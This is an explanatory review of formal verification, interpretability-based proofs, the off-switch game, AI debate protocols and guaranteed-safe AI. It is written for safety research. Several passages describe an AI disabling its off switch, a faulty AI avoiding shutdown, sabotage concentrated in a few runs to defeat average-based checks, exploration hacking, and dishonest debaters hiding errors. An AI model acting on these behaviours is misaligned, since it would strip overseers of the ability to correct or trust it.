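In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, argues that even a model with a few billion weights is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. The competition results don't contradict this, because the largest network in the competition was at least ten times smaller and the questions concerned tiny changes to particular images.

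Researchers have also tried to prove global robustness, which means that no small change to any input changes the output much. This requires comparing two copies of the network over all inputs at once, and Katz and colleagues managed it only for small networks. Researchers are still working on the problem, for example in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026).

### Shorter proofs from understanding

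Understanding how a network works may help people prove more about it with less calculation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a network's weights, which algorithm it has learned. The researchers trained 151 tiny transformers to return the largest number in a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right for 99.92% of all such lists.

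There are only about 16.8 million such lists, so running the network on every one is enough to prove its accuracy. This requires no understanding of the network, but it quickly becomes impossible as the lists get longer, since there are about 10¹⁸ lists of ten numbers.

The networks use a simple method. A transformer's attention mechanism sets how much weight each input item receives. In these networks, raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so a number 5 below the largest gets about 1/480 of the largest number's weight. The network then copies the number with the most weight. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

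This knowledge shortens the proof. For the list 50, 20, 31, 7, the network bases its output on a weighted average of contributions from the four numbers. Gross and colleagues proved that if the network is right for every simpler list made from the largest number (50), the last number (7) and at most one of the others, it is also right for the full list. The proof therefore needs to check only lists with up to three different numbers. The number of combinations is on the order of 64 cubed, however long the lists are.

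Still shorter proofs avoid going through all the combinations of three. Numbers well below the largest receive very little weight, so instead of checking each of them as the third number in a list, the proof can treat them as a group and assume that the list contains the most harmful one. These are the average results for the 151 networks:

| Proof | Approximate operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
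|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check lists with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Treat small numbers as a group | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up bounds | 2 million | 34.9% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row. The guarantee falls because each list that the proof can't settle counts as a mistake. Some of the 102 proof strategies Gross and colleagues tried guaranteed almost nothing.

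They identified small errors with no known structure as the main obstacle. Attention in these networks comes from multiplying several matrices, which are tables of weights. Each matrix is close to a much simpler one, and so is their product. But simplifying each matrix separately and assuming that the leftover errors combine in the worst possible way gives a bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error.

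To see why, suppose a network has ten layers, and each layer usually keeps an error about the same size but could triple it in the worst case. The final error is then usually about as small as the initial one, but a proof that considers only each layer's worst case has to allow for an error 3¹⁰, or 59,049, times larger. To prove a tighter bound, one has to show that the layers' worst cases don't coincide. Gross and colleagues suspected that although they don't, there is often no short reason why.

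Compact proofs may be more useful for checking explanations than for guaranteeing safety. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes them as a way to test any explanation of how a network works, since a faithful explanation should give a short proof with a tight bound. It lists papers by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) that use the same method.

A related approach is to change the network so that it is easier to prove things about. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaced one small mechanism in GPT-2 with a short program and adjusted the resulting model so that it could not bypass the program. The paper then verified the mechanism for a fixed set of 1,280 prompts. Running the model on those prompts would also check its answers, but the proofs show in addition that each of the mechanism's three connections is necessary and that small changes to certain internal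 values don't alter the answer. The proofs don't apply to the original GPT-2.

### Estimates instead of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggested that researchers might deal with accumulating errors by estimating the typical case instead of the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit that funded their project, has been developing this idea since 2022 under the name "heuristic arguments". Researchers making such an argument presume that quantities are independent unless they know of a reason why they are not, and they can revise the argument when they find one.

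In the two-unit network, for example, suppose a and b are random, with every value between −1 and 1 equally likely. Treating a + b and a − b as independent gives an estimate of 1 in 384 for how often y exceeds 3. But the two always add up to 2a, which is never more than 2, so they can't both be large. Taking this into account changes the estimate to 0, which is correct. An oversight like this would invalidate a proof, whereas a heuristic argument is supposed to improve as people point out what it missed.

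ARC wants such estimates mainly for rare events. If a model does something terrible once in a million inputs, testers need about 100 million random inputs to estimate that rate to within roughly 10%. An estimate based on the weights might show that the behaviour is possible without anyone having to observe it. In 2025 ARC's Jacob Hilton and a colleague worked on this problem under the name "low probability estimation".

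Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, report progress on a simple version. Their method starts from a mathematical description of the random inputs and calculates, layer by layer, how the values inside the network are distributed, without running the network on any input. It describes each distribution by its cumulants, a series of quantities that begins with the averages and then the covariances, which measure how pairs of values vary together. Higher-order cumulants describe dependence that covariances miss. In the two-unit example, the covariance of a + b and a − b is zero, and their dependence first appears in the fourth-order cumulants. Tracking more cumulants makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

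For networks with 256 units per layer and four hidden layers, the method beat random sampling at computing budgets that ranged over seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the events became rarer. Wu and colleagues also proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the method needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the width n:

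| Method | Time to reach an average squared error of about ε² |
|---|---|
| Sampling | proportional to n²/ε² |
| Best version of ARC's method | proportional to n/ε² |

The theorem assumes that the functions between layers are polynomials, although the experiments used ReLU. The theorem and the main experiments both cover untrained networks with random weights. This is a serious limitation, because training creates dependencies that a presumption of independence would miss. A network that had learned to behave badly in one rare situation would have very unusual weights. The theorem also bounds only the average error over many random networks, so the estimate for a particular network could be far off. Wu and colleagues used their method to train one network to imitate another without running either on samples, but only in a simple setting.

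### Rounding errors

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that proofs about networks often treat weights as real numbers, while computers store them as floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. He considers the conclusions of such proofs "completely irrelevant".

A tiny network is enough to show the problem. Suppose it computes

y = ReLU((x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000)

With real numbers, y equals x whenever x is positive, so it is easy to prove that y is at least 1 if x is at least 1. But in the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 100 million are 8 apart. If x is 1, the computer rounds the first sum from 100,000,001 to 100,000,000 and y is 0, so the proven bound fails for the network that actually runs.

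The verification competition has had to deal with this problem. In earlier years, the organisers accepted a counterexample if it satisfied the specification to within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that one tool could then prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, the input has to satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers recompute the output with a fixed version of the software. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against tools that proved the property. The organisers admit that the verdict on a borderline case can still depend on how a particular computer runs the network.

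Rounding can also affect the verifier. Reluplex used floating-point numbers for speed and checked regularly that the accumulated error was small, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee correct answers.

Still, "completely irrelevant" is too strong. In the two-unit network, y is at most 2 and the specification allows 3, so a rounding error of 0.0001 makes no difference. Tools can also include rounding in their bounds. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in 2026, say it does this when it runs on an ordinary processor. The objection is stronger for very large networks, where errors can build up over billions of operations, and when an attacker deliberately looks for inputs near the boundary.

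### Robustness and honesty

Even with faster verifiers and better treatment of rounding, researchers would still need to specify what to prove. Robustness to small changes can be defined in one line of mathematics. People would also like to know whether an AI is honest, but nobody can yet define honesty mathematically.

Formally specifying honesty as "for every question, the AI gives the answer it believes" would require defining what a network believes in terms of its weights and internal values. Replacing "the answer it believes" with "the true answer" avoids that problem but describes a different property, since an honest AI can be mistaken. It also requires a formal definition of the truth, which is easy to give for the largest of four numbers but not for whether a medicine is safe for a particular patient. Robustness can't replace honesty in the specification either, because a robust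 AI could tell the same lie however people phrase the question.

One of the competition's benchmarks tests a property fairly close to honesty. EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they aren't human when someone asks, and the benchmark includes a small network for recognising such questions. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the benchmark represents as a point in 30 dimensions. The researchers took questions from a dataset, produced variants with typing errors and different wording, and drew the smallest box around each group of points. The specification requires the network to recognise every point in the box as such a question. The benchmark also includes a similar network for medical questions, and the two networks together gave 1,080 cases. The best tools proved 418 and found counterexamples to the other 662.

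Even for the 418, the theorem doesn't cover wordings whose points lie outside the box, or errors by the language model that produces the points. It also covers only whether the system recognises the question, so the chatbot could still answer that it is human.

Interpretability might eventually help by finding something inside a network that corresponds to belief. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that interpretability methods help people verify and control behaviour without directly addressing how to specify what they want. It adds that several mechanisms can explain the same behaviour equally well. If researchers mistook some other pattern for the network's beliefs, they could prove that its answers always match that pattern and still not know whether the network was honest.

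## Theorems in alignment theory

People can't yet read an AI's goals or beliefs from its weights, so alignment theorists often start with an idealised agent whose goals and beliefs they define themselves. This agent always takes the action it expects to turn out best. A theorem about it can show which conditions an argument for safety depends on, but not how a particular trained network will behave. Two examples are research on whether an AI would let people switch it off and research on whether two AIs can help a person judge questions that the person couldn't answer alone.

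### The off-switch game

An AI with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch even if nobody programmed it to value its own survival. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), Russell and three coauthors looked for an AI that would leave the switch alone. They describe an AI that is considering an action and has three options. It can act before the human can intervene, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human either allows it or presses the switch. The AI is trying to do what is best for the human, but only the human knows whether the action is good.

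Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the AI waits, a human who never makes mistakes will allow the action when it is good and switch the AI off when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for such a human is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better whenever the AI thinks the action could be either good or bad.

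Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability ε. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.4 × ε × 10 = 6 − 10ε

This is more than 2 only if ε is below 0.4. The limit becomes much stricter as the AI becomes more confident.

| AI's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a faultless human | Human error rate at which waiting stops being better |
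|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 9.98 | 9.99 | 0.1% |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the AI waits only if it thinks the human is less likely than itself to be wrong. The result therefore depends mostly on the human's judgement, and a more capable AI may have good reason to trust that judgement less. As an example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch.

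The paper also covers the case of a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The chance that this human makes the wrong choice about an action worth +U or −U is 1/(1 + e^(U/β)), where β measures how unreliable the human is. If β is 5, the human is wrong 45% of the time when U is 1, 12% when U is 10 and about 0.005% when U is 50. An AI that is 80% confident would bypass the human on small matters but wait for the human on large ones. This is the right pattern for safety, but people also make mistakes about very important things when they don't understand them.

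The theorem counts against the common design in which an AI treats its written goal as certainly correct. Such an AI gains nothing by waiting, and if the human ever makes mistakes, it does better by disabling the switch. Making the AI as uncertain as possible doesn't solve this, because it would then be bad at choosing which actions to propose. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the AI was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. In their game, the AI can learn what the human wants only from the human's decision about the switch. They warned that an AI with another way to find out might disable the switch, learn what the human wants and then decide for itself.

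### A sign error

The theorem also assumes that the AI's beliefs about human preferences are sound. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen if a programmer makes a mistake. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the theory of human-AI cooperation behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, an AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50.

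There is a 10% chance that somebody typed a plus sign instead of the minus sign. The AI then believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, both better than the safe action. If the human orders it to take the safe action or shut down, it concludes that the human has made a mistake. In 5% of cases the sign is wrong and θ is 1, and the AI causes a loss of 50. This reduces the expected value by 2.5, and no outcome is worth more than 2, so the human can expect to lose overall whatever orders they give.

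A faulty AI may be uncertain about what the human wants, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommended, but not consider the truth as one of the possibilities. Their theorem doesn't apply to such an AI. Carey argued that people want an off switch mainly for cases like this, when everything else has gone wrong.

Carey's alternative is to program the AI to shut down whenever it is ordered to, regardless of what it believes. The human can first order the safe action and, if the AI disobeys, order it to shut down. A working AI earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. This requires only one small module to be correct, and people could verify it much as they verified seL4.

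But a faulty AI may find a way to avoid situations in which the shutdown button works. Carey considered giving it a large reward for shutting down, but then a working AI would shut itself down too. Another possibility is to give it exactly the reward it would have received by continuing, but then small differences in reward determine the outcome. If avoiding the button would slightly reduce its reward, the AI accepts the button, but if it can gain slightly by using the button's parts for something else, it avoids the button.

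Later theorists have changed the game and the AI's rewards. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models human irrationality as randomness in what the human is trying to achieve. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) builds on a version by Garber and colleagues in which neither player may see the whole situation. Even a perfectly rational human can then make mistakes, because the AI has information the human lacks. The paper proves that a small set of rewards is enough to make an AI accept correction in an adapted version of that game. It defines the button as working if the AI ends up off whenever it waits and the human replies "off". Carey's objection applies here too, since a programmer can get the sign of one of these rewards wrong, but a few short definitions are easier to check than a description of everything people value.

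### Two debaters and a judge

The off-switch game assumes that the human can tell whether an action is good. That is unrealistic if the AI proposes a large program or a research result that would take weeks to check. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggested training two AIs to argue for opposite answers to a question in front of a human judge, who rewards the winner. They hoped that judging the debate would be much easier than answering the question.

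They supported this with a theorem in which a computer program takes the place of the human judge. The program must work in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Without help, it can answer the questions in the class P. If one AI can give it evidence to check, such as a completed sudoku, it can judge the questions in NP. With two AIs that debate perfectly, it can judge everything in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

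A simple debate shows where the extra power comes from. Suppose Alice claims that a program will answer "yes" after running for about a trillion steps. The judge can check only a single step. Alice has to state what the computer's memory will contain at the halfway point. If her claim is false, at least one half of the computation must contain a mistake, and her opponent Bob picks the half to examine. Alice then states the memory contents halfway through that half, and so on. After 40 rounds only one step is left, because 2⁴⁰ is about a trillion, and the judge checks it. If Alice has told the truth throughout, that step is correct whichever halves Bob picked.

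*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the judge of a debate doesn't have to read the whole transcript. The number of places the judge must check grows only with the logarithm of the question's size, so doubling the size adds only a fixed number of checks.

However, Bob needs to know which half contains the mistake, and he may have to run half a trillion steps himself to find out. The 2018 theorem avoids this problem by giving both debaters unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024) proves that other forms of debate let the honest side win with a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. But these forms require debaters to write out their whole argument in advance, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) explain in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. A debater defending a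 large program, for example, would have to document every part of it in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism.

### Errors that nobody can find

In 2020 the researcher Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, which had come up in debates between people. A dishonest debater, Alice, can exploit the limits of her opponent, Bob, by breaking a false claim into smaller claims so that one of them must be false but neither debater can find out which.

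Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, although she made it by multiplying two large primes that she has since forgotten. Bob can quickly show that it isn't prime with the Miller-Rabin test, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Alice then divides the numbers between 1 and hers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. To refute her, Bob has to choose a range that does contain one, then a smaller range within it, and so on until he reaches a factor. He could soon find 7 or 11 if the number were 77, but for Alice's number he would have to solve the factoring problem that protects Rabin's encryption scheme.

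Bob could choose at random, but if only one of ten claims is false at each level, he would follow the false claim through six levels in only one debate in a million. Training would therefore almost never reward him for being right. The 2018 theorem is still true, but Barnes's example shows how heavily it depends on the assumption of unlimited computing power.

### The prover-estimator theorem

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed Bob's task. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, now gives the probability that each is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a claim to examine further and bets on whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.

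Suppose one of her ten claims is false and nobody knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice bets that one of these numbers is too low, she gains 0.1 when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false:

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Betting that it is too high also earns her nothing on average. Bob can therefore be sure that her main claim is false without finding the error, and Alice can't profit from hiding the error. She also receives a reward at the start based on how well her answer agrees with Bob's probability for the main claim, so she does better by telling the truth.

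The theorem shows that an honest Alice can guarantee herself a certain average reward whatever Bob does. If she is dishonest, then for any strategy she uses, some Bob with only moderately more computing power can hold her average reward close to that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, so lying reduces her reward.

The first part requires Alice to know the answers to all the smaller claims and to have a stable argument, which means that small errors in Bob's probabilities can't add up to a large error about the main claim. Suppose her main claim is true but depends on all ten smaller claims, as in a mathematical proof. A dishonest Bob can say there is a 50% chance that exactly one of them is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. He is then only 5 percentage points off on each smaller claim but 50 points off on the main one, an error ten times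 as large. If the main claim instead needs only six of eleven pieces of evidence to be correct, and Bob is 5 points off on each piece, he can be at most about 9 points off on the main claim, or 1.83 times as much.

This factor can apply again at every level. Over six levels, a factor of 10 multiplies to a million, and a factor of 1.83 to about 38. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows in the same proportion, so it would be impractical to train on debates about arguments of the first type.

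The second part doesn't require stability, so an unstable argument makes the method less useful but not less safe. The exception is when people create stability by collecting many pieces of evidence and taking a vote. The pieces must then be independent, which the debate doesn't check. For example, eleven articles that all repeat one faulty measurement would count as eleven pieces of evidence.

In July 2026 Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in the main theorem of the paper's first version. The corrected proof shows that Alice answers fewer than 5% of questions wrongly once training has reached equilibrium, if she lacks the answers on at most 1% of questions and a stable argument on at most another 1%. At equilibrium, Bob has learned nearly the best reply to Alice, and she can't do noticeably better by changing her strategy. The limit on such gains is strict. With six levels and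 a factor of 1.83, the proof requires that neither debater can gain more than about 0.00014 on average, although the reward in the last round can be as large as 1.

The proof also doesn't give developers a way to find the right Bob. It shows that he exists and isn't too large, but it builds his strategy by correcting his probabilities whenever Alice could tell them apart from the truth, and these corrections use the true answers, which nobody has. The limit on his size grows exponentially with the number of smaller claims per round, so that number has to stay small.

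In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the online summary of the result, Barnes admired the technical work but did not think it much changed how serious the problem was. A judge could always stay safe by ignoring every argument that might hide an error. In Barnes's view, the hard part was to accept long, delicate honest arguments while rejecting dishonest ones that look the same, and the new protocol did not solve the original examples. Irving added in the same discussion that Alice and Bob need similar abilities, for instance by being copies of one model, because a much stronger Alice can hide things from Bob.

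Theorists have since tried to improve on the result. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a protocol whose guarantees hold in the worst case instead of on average, but still only for problems with stable arguments. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) removes the second AI by assuming that the computation tolerates some errors. It leaves open which realistic tasks meet that assumption, and how to check a task when people can't describe the steps for carrying it out.

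### A safety case with empty boxes

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute work out where a debate theorem would fit into a safety case. They imagine an AI that does research for the company that built it. In about 12 hours in an offline data centre, it does one or two weeks of human work and sends back a paper. The company then resets the data centre. Buhl and colleagues mainly want to prevent the AI from sabotaging the research, for example by faking results. They define honesty as giving correct answers. Their argument consists of four claims.

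| Claim | What mathematics could contribute | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the AI to debate about as well as it can | A proof that good debaters exist without needing unrealistic computing power | Whether training finds them, and whether the AI held back during training |
| An AI that debates well mostly gives correct answers | A proof that the debate gives nearly the same answers as an exhaustive one covering every argument and counterargument | Whether judges are accurate and arguments are stable |
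| The AI's error rate stays low after release | Little | Whether continued training keeps up with new situations |
| The remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm | A calculation from the error rate | How many bad actions sabotage would take, and whether separate runs can cooperate |

The prover-estimator theorem belongs mainly in the second row, but it also supports the existence of good debaters in the first. Buhl and colleagues left two of their evidence boxes blank, one for stability and one for their hunch that exploration hacking is the main obstacle to reaching the right equilibrium. In exploration hacking, an AI avoids trying certain successful strategies so that training won't reinforce them. They knew of no reliable way to rule this out.

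The second row has other gaps. An experienced researcher may know that an experiment is a bad idea without being able to break the reason into smaller claims. A dishonest debater might also use a word in different senses in two claims, and a judge who sees only one claim wouldn't notice. Prover-estimator debate does not prevent this. Training would also rely on a model that imitates human judges, so people would have to test both the judges and the model.

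The calculation in the last row depends on how bad actions are distributed across runs. Suppose the AI takes 1,000 actions in a run, 0.1% of them are bad on average, and sabotage requires ten bad actions in one run. If bad actions are independent, the chance of sabotage in a given run is about one in ten million. But an AI trying to sabotage the research might behave perfectly in most runs and save its bad actions for a few. In that case, the average alone implies only that the chance is at most 10%.

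Buhl and colleagues concluded that the argument is not strong with current techniques. They also restricted it to low-stakes settings, where a few mistakes do little harm, and expected the most dangerous future systems not to meet this condition. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally for departing from practice in other industries, where engineers use safety cases to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. AI researchers have tended to use them to justify a finished system.

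### Training real debaters

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play prover-estimator debate. Models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters debated questions about long passages, and larger commercial models judged the final claims. The 1-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%. The prover's reward was mostly negative, and training hardly changed its behaviour. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the smaller claims had little to do with the main one, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could read the passage.

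Guan and Hou did not regard this as a refutation of the theorem, but they thought the gap between the game's incentives and what training can learn was not due to scale alone. Their experiment can't settle that, because they lacked the computing power to train larger models properly. It also did not test whether the protocol defeats hidden errors, since the debates were short and they did not measure obfuscation. It did show that an honest equilibrium is little help if training can't get close to it. They suggest teaching the estimator to give accurate probabilities before it faces a prover that is also learning.

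Experiments with simpler debates have had mixed results. According to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), most positive findings come from tests where the debaters can read a text that the judge can't, so a debater can help just by quoting it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested the harder case, where the judge has all the information but can't follow it, using programming problems and visual puzzles. Debate raised weak judges' scores by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models and tasks, and did not help in the other two.

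The results also depend on who is judging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the finding in its title. This is a problem for the safety case, which relies on a model to stand in for human judges during training. However, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debate makes it harder for a model to earn rewards by tricking an AI judge, and that extra rounds help more when the judge is weaker. Both findings could be true, because a judge that seldom revises its judgments might still give better rewards on average with debate than without it.

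Even a debate that reaches the correct answer can do harm. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that honest debaters can reveal undesirable information in the transcript. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael rejects the idea that solving debate would solve alignment by letting people ask a truthful AI what to do.

### Idealised agents and trained networks

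The most general objection to these theorems is that trained networks may not resemble the agents in them. The AI in the off-switch game calculates what the human's decision will reveal about the value of an action. A language model might instead leave its switch alone because it was trained on examples of doing so, or disable it because the switch interfered with a coding task. The theorem doesn't predict either behaviour, but is consistent with both. A commenter in the forum discussion *Scalable oversight* raised a similar objection to debate, that nothing ensures a model trained on debates is trying to win them.

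This objection is stronger against the off-switch theorem than against the debate theorem, which doesn't mention what Alice and Bob want. The debate theorem treats them as functions that turn questions into answers, and equilibrium means only that other functions would not score noticeably higher. A model that argues well out of habit satisfies this as well as one that wants to win. But the result covers only the kinds of questions used in training, and a model with aims of its own might behave differently on others. Buhl and colleagues' argument therefore requires training to continue after release.

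*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that theorists should make learning central, because their work so far assumes that problems have a formal structure people can check. Guan and Hou's results suggest the same conclusion.

Until such a theory exists, the current theorems can help experimenters decide what to measure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise training Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that Alice always faces an opponent close to the best one. They point out that Alice's average reward should indicate whether training has worked, because an Alice who often lies can reach the honest level only if Bob is weak. One test Buhl and colleagues propose is to stop training Alice but keep training Bob. If her reward then falls sharply, her earlier success came partly from Bob's weakness. If it doesn't fall, that is some evidence that she is playing honestly,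 though Bob might have stopped improving for another reason.

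## The programme that aimed at whole-system guarantees

A debate theorem applies to a trained AI only if training has taught the AI to play the game well, and nobody can yet check that reliably. Some researchers want a guarantee that doesn't depend on what the AI has learned. Before the AI could take an action, a machine would check a proof that the action is safe, so that even a dishonest AI could do no harm. The proof would have to cover the action's effects on the world, which would make the guarantee end-to-end.

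### Hardware that runs only proven code

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) made the strongest case for whole-system guarantees. It assumes that people will face hostile AI systems far more capable than themselves. Tests can reveal faults in an AI but can't show that none are left. Training can make bad behaviour rarer without eliminating it, and anyone can retrain a model whose weights have leaked. But no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. Proofs are also much easier to check than to find, and one proof checker is only about 300 lines of Python. People would need to understand that checker and the specification, but not the AI or its proofs.

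Their plan was for AI to discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as ordinary programs with proofs attached, known as proof-carrying code. Powerful chips would run nothing else. They expected few of the finished programs to be neural networks, because systems such as language models looked too messy inside to verify easily. They didn't expect the replacements to perform worse, because they thought networks were better at learning algorithms but not at running them. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example in which software turned a network that had learned addition into a Python program. The researchers then proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those the network never saw in training.

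Tegmark and Omohundro describe a scenario in which a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, pays a laboratory to make its DNA and spreads it with drones. To prevent this, they want the design software, the chips it runs on, the factory that makes the chips, the DNA machine and the drones all to require proofs of safety. If five independent checks each missed one attempt in ten, only one in 100,000 would get past all of them. But if every device used the same proof checker, one bug like Lean's in July 2026 could defeat all five. The plan would also need a worldwide standard and a lot of money. They asked whether human survival was worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion, when the world economy produced about $105 trillion a year.

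They also argued that nothing weaker than proof would be enough. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that a statement has a proof if it holds in every case the axioms allow. A computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful AI might find.

The logic is sound for an exact description of a computer, but an attack can exist that nobody can find. Suppose a login requires a random key of 256 binary digits. Nobody can prove that an intruder without the key will never get in, because a lucky guess would work. But finding the key at a billion billion guesses a second would take about 10⁵¹ years on average, and the owner needs only a low enough limit on the intruder's chances.

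### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) allowed for such limits. Its 17 authors included Tegmark, Omohundro, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The paper proposed that an AI should come with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model predicts how the AI's actions would affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier checks that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

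Suppose an AI orders fuel for a remote power station, which starts with ten tankloads and has room for any number. The specification is that the chance of ever running out must be below 0.1%. In the world model, the stock each week grows by one load with probability 2/3 and otherwise shrinks by one. No simulation can run forever, but the AI can offer a short certificate. It gives a stock of r loads the score 2⁻ʳ, so an empty store scores 1. The average score one week later is

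2/3 × 2⁻⁽ʳ⁺¹⁾ + 1/3 × 2⁻⁽ʳ⁻¹⁾ = 2⁻ʳ

which is the same as the score now. If a score is never negative and its average never rises, the chance that it ever reaches 1 is at most its starting value. Here that is 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.098%, so the station meets the specification. The verifier needs to check only the equation and the starting value.

If the chance of growth is really 60%, the risk of running out is 1.7%, about 18 times the proven limit. The designers can instead require a proof that holds for every chance of growth from 60% upwards. Such a proof exists, but it requires the station to start with 18 loads instead of ten. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend the same approach for human behaviour, which is hard to predict. The world model allows a range of behaviour, and the proof has to cover all of it, much as the RSS theorem covers every way the car in front might brake within set limits.

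They think writing a world model may often be easier than understanding the AI that acts in that world. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. For complicated environments, they expect AI to help write the model and experts to check it.

### How strong the guarantee is

Dalrymple and colleagues don't always use "guarantee" to mean a proof that harm is impossible. They rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. To see the difference between the grades, suppose a controller fails in three of the million equally likely situations it can meet.

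| Kind of verifier | What it might establish |
|---|---|
| Proof of a limit | The controller fails in at most five situations in a million |
| Search that measures how much it has covered | After 900,000 situations without a failure, the failure rate is at most 10% |
| Search that would cover everything if it ran forever | No limit at any particular time, though it would eventually find all three failures |
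| Standard tests | No limit, though the tests may find a failure |

They say that strong guarantees require one of the first two kinds. But their definition of guaranteed safe AI also allows estimates that approach the right answer as computing power increases. Such an estimate could still be far off when somebody has to decide whether to switch the AI on.

Every grade depends on the world model. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step. If the AI provably meets the specification in the model for n steps, it meets the specification in reality with probability at least

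(1 − ε)ⁿ

With one step an hour for a year, n is 8,760. If ε is one in 10,000, the guaranteed probability is 42%. If ε is one in a million, it is 99.1%. To reach 99.9%, the designers would need an ε of about one in nine million, because a better proof can't raise the probability for a given ε.

Guarantees are possible over shorter periods. With ε at one in 10,000, the guarantee for a single day is 99.8%. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving an AI for a limited time and comparing the world model's predictions with events as they happen. If the predictions don't match, a simple backup system would take over.

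### The DNA machine

Laboratories use machines that build DNA to order, and Tegmark and Omohundro want these machines to run only with a proof of safety. The definition of "safe" determines what that would involve.

Dalrymple and colleagues mention a narrow version, a DNA synthesis machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Its specification might be that no DNA it produces contains a sequence from a list of prohibited ones. The system model would have to cover the program that checks orders against the list, the hardware that assembles the DNA, and whatever an attacker might do, such as opening the case. Engineers have proved comparable properties of software, but much less about tamper-proof hardware.

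This specification has to compare the proteins that DNA sequences produce, and also exclude close variants, because a list of exact sequences would miss nearly all the ways to encode a given protein. Cells read DNA three units at a time, and each group of three stands for one building block of a protein. Most building blocks can be encoded by several different groups, about three on average, so a protein of 100 blocks has roughly 3¹⁰⁰, or 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible DNA sequences. Even with this specification, a customer might order harmless-looking pieces and join them at home, and the theorem about each order would still be true.

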